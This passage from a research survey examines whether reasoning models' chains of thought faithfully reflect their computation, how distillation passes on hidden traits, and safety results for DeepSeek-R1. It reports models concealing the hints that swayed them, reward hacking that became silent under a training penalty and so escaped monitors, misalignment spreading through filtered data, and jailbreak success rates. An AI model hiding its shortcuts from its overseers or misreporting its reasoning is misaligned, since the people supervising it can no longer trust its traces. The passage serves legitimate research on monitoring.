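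Boppana and colleagues call text like the first trace performative. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish. Those traces contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realizations or backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Expressed doubt is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty. But the paper's statement that such doubt occurs "almost exclusively" alongside large internal shifts is stronger than these rates support, and the timing of doubts and shifts did not match consistently.

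Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the same effect across nine models and seven benchmarks. At each step they checked whether the model internally gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and whether the trace had already stated that answer. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of 168,302 mismatches, 58.0% were steps where the trace continued while the internal probability hardly changed. Replacing the text of such steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

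The replacement test is good evidence that those steps contributed little. The 61.9% figure is less reliable. The measure can't detect that a model has settled on a wrong answer, and a model guessing between two possible answers could exceed 0.3. Agreement also ranged from 4% to 92% depending on the model and the task, so the average is a poor guide to any one trace.

Decisions about actions can form early as well. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict whether a model would call an external tool from its activations before it generated any text. *Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite for a model that decides whether to act or abstain. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its probes scored 0.64 to 0.68 through three quarters of the trace. A prediction from the text alone scored 0.631, so the activations added almost nothing. At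 the end of the trace the probe score jumped to 0.976. The paper warns that a probe there may only be detecting what the model has just written, so the jump doesn't show when the decision formed. The flat scores before the jump are the stronger evidence that this model had not decided in advance.

### Changing the activations

A probe shows that information about the answer is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations. Zhang and colleagues built pairs of questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. The distilled R1 models they tested wrote a trace and an answer for each. The researchers then copied the activations at one word of the first trace into the same place in the second, and measured how far this moved the model towards the first answer.

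On Zhang and colleagues' scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete change of answer. In the example they show in detail, the effect reached about 0.5. They describe the answers as flipping, but at 0.5 the two answers would be about equally likely if the model had favored each equally strongly in the run that produced it. The changed word was the one in the trace's closing phrase that determines the answer. The experiment therefore shows that these models' answers depend partly on the trace's conclusion, but it does not test whether the earlier steps led to that conclusion.

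Esakkiraja and colleagues altered models' activations to push them towards the opposite decision about whether to use a tool. This reversed the decision in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The traces then often contained justifications for the new decision rather than objections to it, so the stated reasons had not caused the change. However, a model has no ordinary way to detect that someone has altered its activations, so it is stronger evidence against a trace if it leaves out something in the prompt that influenced the answer.

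### The hint test

In the standard test of whether a trace reports what influenced the answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question once as it is and once with a hint towards a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they assume that the hint caused the switch and check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches for which it does.

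*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes the best-known results, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and R1 did so 39% of the time. In a related experiment, a model trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026. The models answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint and switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

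Young also used a second method, which accepted a trace if it contained certain keywords and sent the remaining traces to three other language models. The two methods disagreed sharply on some hints:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favors this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
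| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The definition matters a lot for the professor hint, because a trace that contains "the professor said" passes the keyword test even if the model then presents its answer as the result of independent reasoning. The three judges also saw only 4,000 characters of each trace, roughly 1,000 tokens, while several models typically wrote three times as much.

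R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the hosted model. The rise is therefore not evidence that models have become more open since 2025. The ranking within Young's study is more informative because all the models saw the same questions and hints.

In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, though an answer written for a reader leaves out most of the working anyway. Either way, someone who sees only the answer is much less likely to learn about the hint. Outsiders can't run this test properly on the leading hosted models because their raw traces are hidden.

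*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might lead a model to examine option B first and find a good argument for it. That argument would then have contributed to the answer, even though the trace doesn't say why the model started with B. The hint test detects only one kind of omission, so a high score doesn't rule out others.

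Lewis-Lim and colleagues combined the hint test with step-by-step probabilities and found both mismatches from the chemistry example. In two distilled models, traces that never mentioned the hint often gradually raised the probability of the hinted answer, so they influenced the answer but left out an important cause. In QwQ-32B, the probability of the hinted answer was high from the start and stayed there, even when the trace mentioned the hint and so included the cause of an answer it had little effect on.

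*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) concludes that models don't acknowledge when the reasoning in their traces has influenced their answers. Asking a model afterwards how it reached an answer is therefore a poor substitute for reading the trace.

### How students compare with their teachers

Distillation doesn't involve comparing the teacher's text with the student's own computation, so a student can learn to write "let me check" without checking anything. A student trained on R1's traces also writes in the first person partly because DeepSeek edited R1's style to sound like a person thinking.

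The trace can still be useful to the student. In the experiments above, students depended on their traces more than the full reasoning models did. Boppana and colleagues found a similar difference between R1 and four of its Qwen students on MMLU-Redux. At the start of the trace, a probe could predict the answers of larger models better, although the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter students were much alike. For the smallest student, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, probably because the small student has to work out what R1 can recall. R1 behaves the same way on questions that are hard enough.

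Li, Yang and colleagues compared students with ordinary Qwen models of the same size. The figures show how often the internal measure and the written trace agreed:

| Size | Qwen2.5-Instruct | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 72.4% | 71.9% |
| 14 billion | 50.1% | 55.7% |
| 32 billion | 66.3% | 55.7% |

Distillation had no consistent effect. About nine tenths of the drop at 32 billion parameters comes from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro. The 7-billion-parameter pair is not a close match either, because DeepSeek built that student on a Qwen model specialized in mathematics. There is even less evidence on reporting, because Young tested R1 but none of its distilled students and so did not directly compare how often teacher and student acknowledge hints.

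How developers produce the traces can matter more than who wrote them. Some methods show a model the correct answer and have it write reasoning that leads there, as in the second half of *STaR*'s loop. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) varied only whether the writer could see the answer. Training on traces written with the answer in view lowered the MATH-500 score by 16.2 points. Most of the drop came from traces that stated the answer early instead of deriving it. Telling the writer to derive the result first recovered about two thirds of the loss. All of these traces could still pass a check of the final answer.

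Traces reconstructed from a teacher's visible answers may also differ from the teacher's original reasoning. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) tests such reconstructions on MiMo, an open model whose real traces are available for comparison. The paper points out that a student's improved accuracy does not show that the method recovered the teacher's original reasoning. Wang does not claim that TraceForge, which aims to produce useful training text, recovers it.

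Training can also make traces more informative. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) define reasoning as faithful when the relevant information passes from the prompt to the answer only through the trace. When they controlled this flow during training, models described their shortcuts more openly and, in some settings, followed fewer wrong hints.

### Google's accidental penalty

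Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning a less reliable record of what the model did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well through an unintended shortcut, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. Open discussion of such shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61% during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

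If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have increased from about 11 to 46, while acknowledged ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80, or about 10%. So the 61% drop mostly reflects how much the model wrote about shortcuts. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the behavior was improving a lot when it was getting worse.

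In a similar run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This comparison supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused more shortcuts, which reinforcement learning can encourage anyway. The evidence from both runs is small-scale, since the affected run was an existing small one that did not produce any released model.

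### Should developers leave traces alone?

The essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on its reasoning or the methods they use to inspect it. Developers read the trace to detect misbehavior, and OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* found that doing so exposed reward hacking far better than watching actions and outputs alone. But if training rewards harmless-looking traces, the model will produce them whether or not its behavior improves.

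Keeping traces out of the reward calculation takes careful engineering. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's traces to that calculation in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6 had already been affected by a smaller one. The post argues that such errors reduce confidence in what the traces reveal, and that later models could inherit the problem if developers use these traces to start their training.

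It is unclear how much harm the error did. One reply points out that the affected episodes involved computer use, office work and some science problems, where the reward should depend only on whether the model completed the task. Another answers that a grader able to read the trace might well penalize a stated intention to cheat. A third notes that Opus 4.8 had much less exposure to the error than Opus 4.7 but did not differ significantly from it in tests of how well its reasoning could be monitored. According to the post, these accidents were probably not the main reason Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's.

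*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes earlier findings on deliberately training the trace as inconsistent, with monitoring becoming less effective in some experiments but not all. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards or penalizes. A penalty for admitting to shortcuts gives the model a direct reason to hide them. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language also scored the trace, but it gave the model no such reason.

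Distillation complicates the rule further, because a student trained to reproduce a teacher's traces never has an unsupervised trace of its own. If the teacher took shortcuts that its traces omit, the student learns from those incomplete traces.

### Reading traces as thoughts

Some researchers object to treating traces as thoughts. The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* makes this objection partly because small models solved mazes well after training on traces from unrelated mazes. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studies what can justifiably be inferred from a trace alone, using grade-school mathematics, where the steps can be checked. As its title indicates, a right answer can follow an invalid trace.

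Levy and colleagues, quoted in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, instead describe a trace as an "externalized computational state", where the model keeps intermediate results that later steps use. On this view, the number 419,430 in the base-16 problem works like a value in a computer's memory. It matters to the answer, but the model did not write it to inform anyone.

Boppana and colleagues attribute the mixture of useful and misleading text to what training rewards. Training rewards right answers, and a relevant, mostly true trace helps a model reach them. Training doesn't reward a model for being brief or for revealing that its answer is already settled. This explanation fits the "New World Order" trace, which stays on topic but takes a long time to reach a conclusion that was available at the start.

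Traces still have some value as evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites two studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. The contrast between MMLU-Redux and GPQA Diamond is consistent with this. According to Young, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argue that a trace can be very useful for monitoring even if it doesn't exactly mirror the internal computation. A trace in which a model plans to cheat is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the model is behaving well.

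*Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends that researchers who use traces as evidence test whether the traces reflect what the model relied on, and report the result. It treats the validity of the reasoning as a separate question, because a trace can accurately reflect reasoning that is wrong.

The difference between these positions matters most when a trace seems to express a motive. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites an investigation of a large group of interacting agents by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One agent's trace included a passage about whether to sacrifice its own success to benefit the group. To test whether that passage influenced what the agent did next, researchers could remove it and have the agent continue many times, as Bogdan and colleagues did with sentences in math traces. Even a strong effect would not show that the agent felt loyal to the group.

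## What else students take over from their teachers

A student that learns to predict every token of a trace can pick up much more than a way of solving problems, and sometimes the extra trait is easy to see. *R1dacted* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek's six distilled models with 10,030 prompts on sensitive topics that R1 censors. One of these models replied that it was DeepSeek-R1 and referred the user to the official documentation. DeepSeek had built the model from Qwen or Llama, so it must have learned that name from DeepSeek's training examples. Students have also picked up traits from carefully filtered data that showed no sign of them.

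### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in July 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". They filtered the lists and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on them. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named its teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite.

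In *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, Brodsky describes an experiment with a misaligned teacher, a model that researchers had fine-tuned to give bad or evasive answers. The teacher wrote reasoning traces that solved mathematics problems step by step. The researchers filtered out explicit signs of the misalignment, and the traces they kept looked correct in content and format. A student fine-tuned on these traces still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions. Control students trained on an aligned teacher's traces did not, so training on mathematics alone does not explain the change.

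Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from a misaligned student model's reply to a user who was fed up with her husband. It also quotes Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature* and thinks the largest AI companies are more likely to pass on such traits by accident than through deliberate misuse.

### Why a shared base model matters

The study includes a mathematical argument that training on a teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher if both started from the same weights. A simplified version shows why the topic of the training data need not matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change $d$, and let $g$ be the gradient of one of the model's outputs, which shows how that output responds to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $g \cdot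 d$. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

$$s = \eta\,(g \cdot d)\,g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \cdot d = \eta\,(g \cdot d)^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The result is never negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher, whatever the prompt was about. The weights that make the teacher love owls also slightly affect the numbers it writes, and a student that copies the numbers shifts the same weights. If the student starts from different weights, its gradient is different too and the guarantee disappears. The argument covers one small step, while real fine-tuning takes many, so it makes the effect plausible but does not predict its size.

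In the original experiments, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to a Qwen2.5 model. Cloud told Brodsky that the effect occurs only when teacher and student come from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that teacher and student must share starting weights, because the student needs the same internal structures linking the trait to the numbers.

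In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that this is too strict. They used families of small open models, some of which differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their pretraining data. The table covers the Pythia family, mostly models with 160 million parameters. It shows how many students favored the target animal more than every control student did, and the median gain in probability among those students.

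| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The medians include only students that beat every control, so they overstate the typical effect in the lower rows. The effect does not require a shared base model, but without one it was usually tiny in these experiments.

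Subliminal transfer is unlikely to explain much of what DeepSeek's distilled models learned, because their teacher, R1, was built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, while the students were built on Qwen and Llama. The on-policy distillation that developers adopted in 2026 is more susceptible to subliminal transfer, because teacher and student usually share a base model.

### How robust the effect is

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiments. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. In the most striking case, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants,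 dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved those animals. The group could not repeat the GPT-4.1 experiments because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for those models.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on the training method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. A Qwen2.5-7B student mentioned wolves 50% of the time at rank 32, but only 1% at rank 2 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves 50% of the time when tested with the same system prompt as in training, but only 13% of the time when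 tested without one.

Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, so transfer does not require LoRA in every model. The effect depends on the model, the trait and the training settings, so a developer who finds no transfer in one setup can't assume that another is safe.

Researchers have also partly explained how the trait passes from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the transfer to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote the data eliminated nearly all the transfer. Adding it to a model that had not been told to favor anything was enough to produce the effect.

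Having one model rewrite another's traces may not keep unwanted traits out of the student, because the rewriting model can add traits of its own. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher that loved dolphins paraphrased sentences by other writers. Students trained on its paraphrases became 19 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins when the sentences were unrelated to dolphins, and 18 points more likely when the sentences described dolphins as vicious. Neutral paraphrases of the hostile sentences had no clear effect.

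### Misaligned teachers and correct mathematics

Most of these tests used numbers and harmless preferences. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues came closer to the original experiment with traces in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026). They fine-tuned models to give harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and used them as teachers for fresh copies of the original model. One set of training prompts was harmless and covered many subjects, and the other contained problems from MATH. A Gemini model filtered out any misaligned text the teacher wrote for the general prompts.

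The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct students then gave coherent but misaligned responses. The original model did so 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

| Training method | General prompts | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching all the teacher's probabilities on its own text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

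Students picked up much less of the misalignment from mathematics, although they saw six times as many mathematics examples. On-policy distillation did not prevent the transfer, even though the teacher wrote none of the text. For Qwen3-14B, Askin and colleagues also removed misaligned text from the student's attempts before each update, but the student still ended up about as misaligned as without this filtering.

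The most telling test used the reference solutions from the MATH dataset. A misaligned teacher wrote none of this text and supplied only its probabilities for each next token. The students still gave misaligned responses 21.8% of the time. Checking the text could not have prevented this, because the misalignment came from the teacher's probabilities.

However, these comparisons are with the original model, and fine-tuning on mathematics might weaken a model's safety training somewhat, whoever the teacher is. Comparing the students with those of an aligned teacher, trained on the same problems, would show how much of the rise comes from the teacher's misalignment. The teachers were also far more misaligned than any model a developer would knowingly use.

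Filtering may also help pass a trait to the student. If a teacher tends to delete files without asking and a filter removes every example of this, the remaining examples are harmless, but which ones are missing depends on the trait. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) raises this possibility after finding that unsafe habits passed through filtered records of agents' work. In eight of ten conditions, students were more unsafe when the filter had removed more data. That pattern could easily be chance, and a stronger trait in the teacher would also cause the filter to remove more data. With larger models, the trait still passed even though the filter kept most of the data, so heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation. The paper's experiments did not locate the signal in the data.

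### How safe R1 is without its filter

R1's own weaknesses are much easier to observe. DeepSeek runs the model behind an external filter, which it calls a risk control system. The filter compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If any match, DeepSeek-V3 reviews the conversation against a list of safety rules, and the service can withdraw the response. Anyone who downloads R1's weights gets the model without this filter.

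*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports results with and without it. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and GPT-4o judged the responses. For a second test, DeepSeek combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates, wordings designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Model | Unsafe responses, plain questions | Unsafe responses, jailbreaks |
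|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

Without its filter, R1 gave unsafe responses to most jailbreaks, more than twice as often as DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. Something in R1's later training evidently made it more vulnerable, but the two models' training differs in too many ways to attribute this to the long traces alone. The filter also raised R1's refusal rate on plain questions from 5.6% to 27.3%. On questions about illegal behavior, it cut unsafe responses from 28.9% to 6.6%, and DeepSeek's claim that R1 handles these questions exceptionally well is true only with the filter.

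A reasoning trace can be unsafe even when the final answer is acceptable. On HarmBench, a public safety test on which higher scores are better, R1 without its filter scored 58.0 when only the final answer was graded and 35.0 when the trace was graded too. In roughly a quarter of the cases, the final answer was acceptable but the full response was not. A student trained on such responses would learn to produce the unsafe traces along with the acceptable answers. DeepSeek attributes R1's low score mainly to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, so the score does not imply that most of the failing text was dangerous.

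### Whether distilled students are less safe

DeepSeek's students also lack the filter, and they skipped R1's training for harmless answers. One might therefore expect them to be less safe than the models they started from. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared all six students with those models and found a mixed picture:

| Models | Risky content correctly identified | Harmful responses |
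|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 76.2% | 5.6% |
| Distilled students | 74.0% | 3.1% |
| Students after safety training | 83.1% | 1.6% |

The students were slightly worse than their starting models at recognizing risky content but gave fewer harmful responses. The paper also gives averages for the six students and R1 together. If these are simple averages, R1 alone would have scored about 71% on recognition and 0.7% on harmful responses. The students' averages would then lie between those of their starting models and R1 on both measures, which would fit them having moved towards their teacher. But these tests were in Chinese, and four of the six students are based on Alibaba's Qwen models, so the result may not carry over to English or to jailbreaks.

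Further training can repair much of the damage. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) presents versions of the R1 models that identify a risk while reasoning and then refuse. When asked about ways to execute a person, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student lists historical and current methods, while the safety-trained version refuses. The example also shows how safety training can go too far, since someone studying the death penalty could ask the same question.

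The title of *RealSafe-R1* claims safety "without compromising reasoning capability". Supporting that claim requires mathematics and science scores from before and after the training, because a model can lose accuracy on hard problems while its refusals improve. In particular, training on short refusals without traces could cause the collapse of reasoning that Twist and colleagues found. Including traces in the safety examples avoids teaching the model to skip them.

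Distillation from an aligned teacher can also restore most of a misaligned student's safety. Askin and colleagues used it on students they had made misaligned, and all three training methods brought the students close to their original level of safety. The students returned to safe behavior more completely than they had learned unsafe behavior, perhaps because of their extensive earlier safety training.

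### Invented facts

Traces can also affect how often a model hallucinates, or states falsehoods as facts. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found sharply higher rates on three tests, both in models distilled from R1 and in models trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the 200 errors sampled came from wrong reasoning steps.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that models trained only by fine-tuning on a teacher's traces, including DeepSeek's students, hallucinated more than similar models that do not reason at length. So did models trained only by reinforcement learning, while models trained with both methods hallucinated less. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes the benefit of combining the two as disputed. The evidence that fine-tuning on traces alone increases hallucination is more consistent, although it comes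 from models released by mid-2025.

R1, the teacher model, shows no clear sign of an unusual problem itself. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it answered 30.1% correctly, compared with 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3. On a Chinese version, it scored 63.7%, compared with 68.0% for DeepSeek-V3. These scores count only right answers, so they don't show how often a model made up an answer instead of declining to answer.

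*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* suggests that fine-tuning alone teaches a student model the form of a long trace without the ability to search its memory properly. A gap between the teacher's knowledge and the student's could add to this problem. If R1 recalls the date of a little-known treaty in a trace, a student whose earlier training didn't include the date learns to write a precise date anyway. The mismatch would then teach the student to state things it hasn't learned, even if every statement in the trace was true.

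*O1 Replication Journey* (2024) describes a similar early experiment, in which models trained on long traces tried to use search engines and then invented the results. Their scores on factual questions fell, from 69.1% to 62.7% in the worst case and by about a point or less in two others. But they became slightly better at resisting misleading claims in the question, with their score rising from 89.7% to 92.7%.

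### Needless steps

Students also write more than they need to, and some of the excess comes directly from the training data. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* trained models on grade-school problems whose solutions were correct but included unnecessary steps, and the models then included such steps in their own solutions. When the researchers kept a problem the same but asked for a different quantity, the models still did calculations that only the original question had required. Filtering the training data by final answer would not remove any of these examples.

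Students can also introduce invalid reasoning that was not in their training data. Another model in the same study learned only from valid traces without unnecessary steps, but on the hardest problems 31.6% of its correct answers followed an invalid trace.

Developers can spot some bad habits in a teacher's traces, such as stating a known answer early instead of deriving it, and reject the teacher before doing any fine-tuning. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* measured that habit in a small sample of traces, and the results correctly ranked eight models by how much harm their traces would do as training data.

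### Loops

The most extreme form of excess length is a loop, in which a model repeats the same text until it reaches its output limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. They tested each model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, with 20 attempts per problem at each of six temperatures.

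All the reasoning models looped at low temperature, and students looped much more often than their teachers. At temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable token, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 model looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4%. Among DeepSeek's students, the rate was 76% for the smallest Qwen model and 37% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Loops were also more common on hard problems. The same OpenThinker3 model looped in 51% of attempts at the hardest third of problems and 13% of attempts at the easiest third.

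A student that had copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore blame errors in learning, and they show with a simple model how such errors could produce loops. Suppose that at some point the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. Restating is easy to learn. The right step depends on the problem, and a student that can't tell it apart from $n-1$ other plausible steps spreads the 70% evenly over all of them:

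$$p(\text{restate}) = 0.3, \qquad p(\text{right step}) = \frac{0.7}{n}.$$

With five plausible steps, the right one has a probability of only 14%, so at temperature zero the student restates the fact. The same options then come up again, and it restates the fact again. This can happen with as few as three plausible steps. The teacher also restated facts, but restating was never its most probable choice.

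One of their examples shows much the same pattern. On an AIME problem about sorting letters into two-letter words, the OpenThinker3 model kept repeating that each word is a sorted pair. When the researchers gave the text before the loop to its teacher, QwQ-32B, it continued without getting stuck and made substantial progress. In another example, the student's reasoning did move forward, but it repeatedly made the same mistake, reached the same contradiction and started over.

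Limited capacity is only one possible cause of such errors. Pipis and colleagues also trained small models on an artificial path-finding task. These models were large enough to represent the right solution, but training failed to find it, and they looped too. So a student may loop because it is too small or because next-token training teaches some steps badly, and comparing students with their teachers doesn't show which.

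Raising the temperature makes a model less likely to repeat its most probable choice, and it removed most of the loops. But even at high temperature, the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B. Randomness helps a student leave a loop, but the student still has to find the right step by chance.
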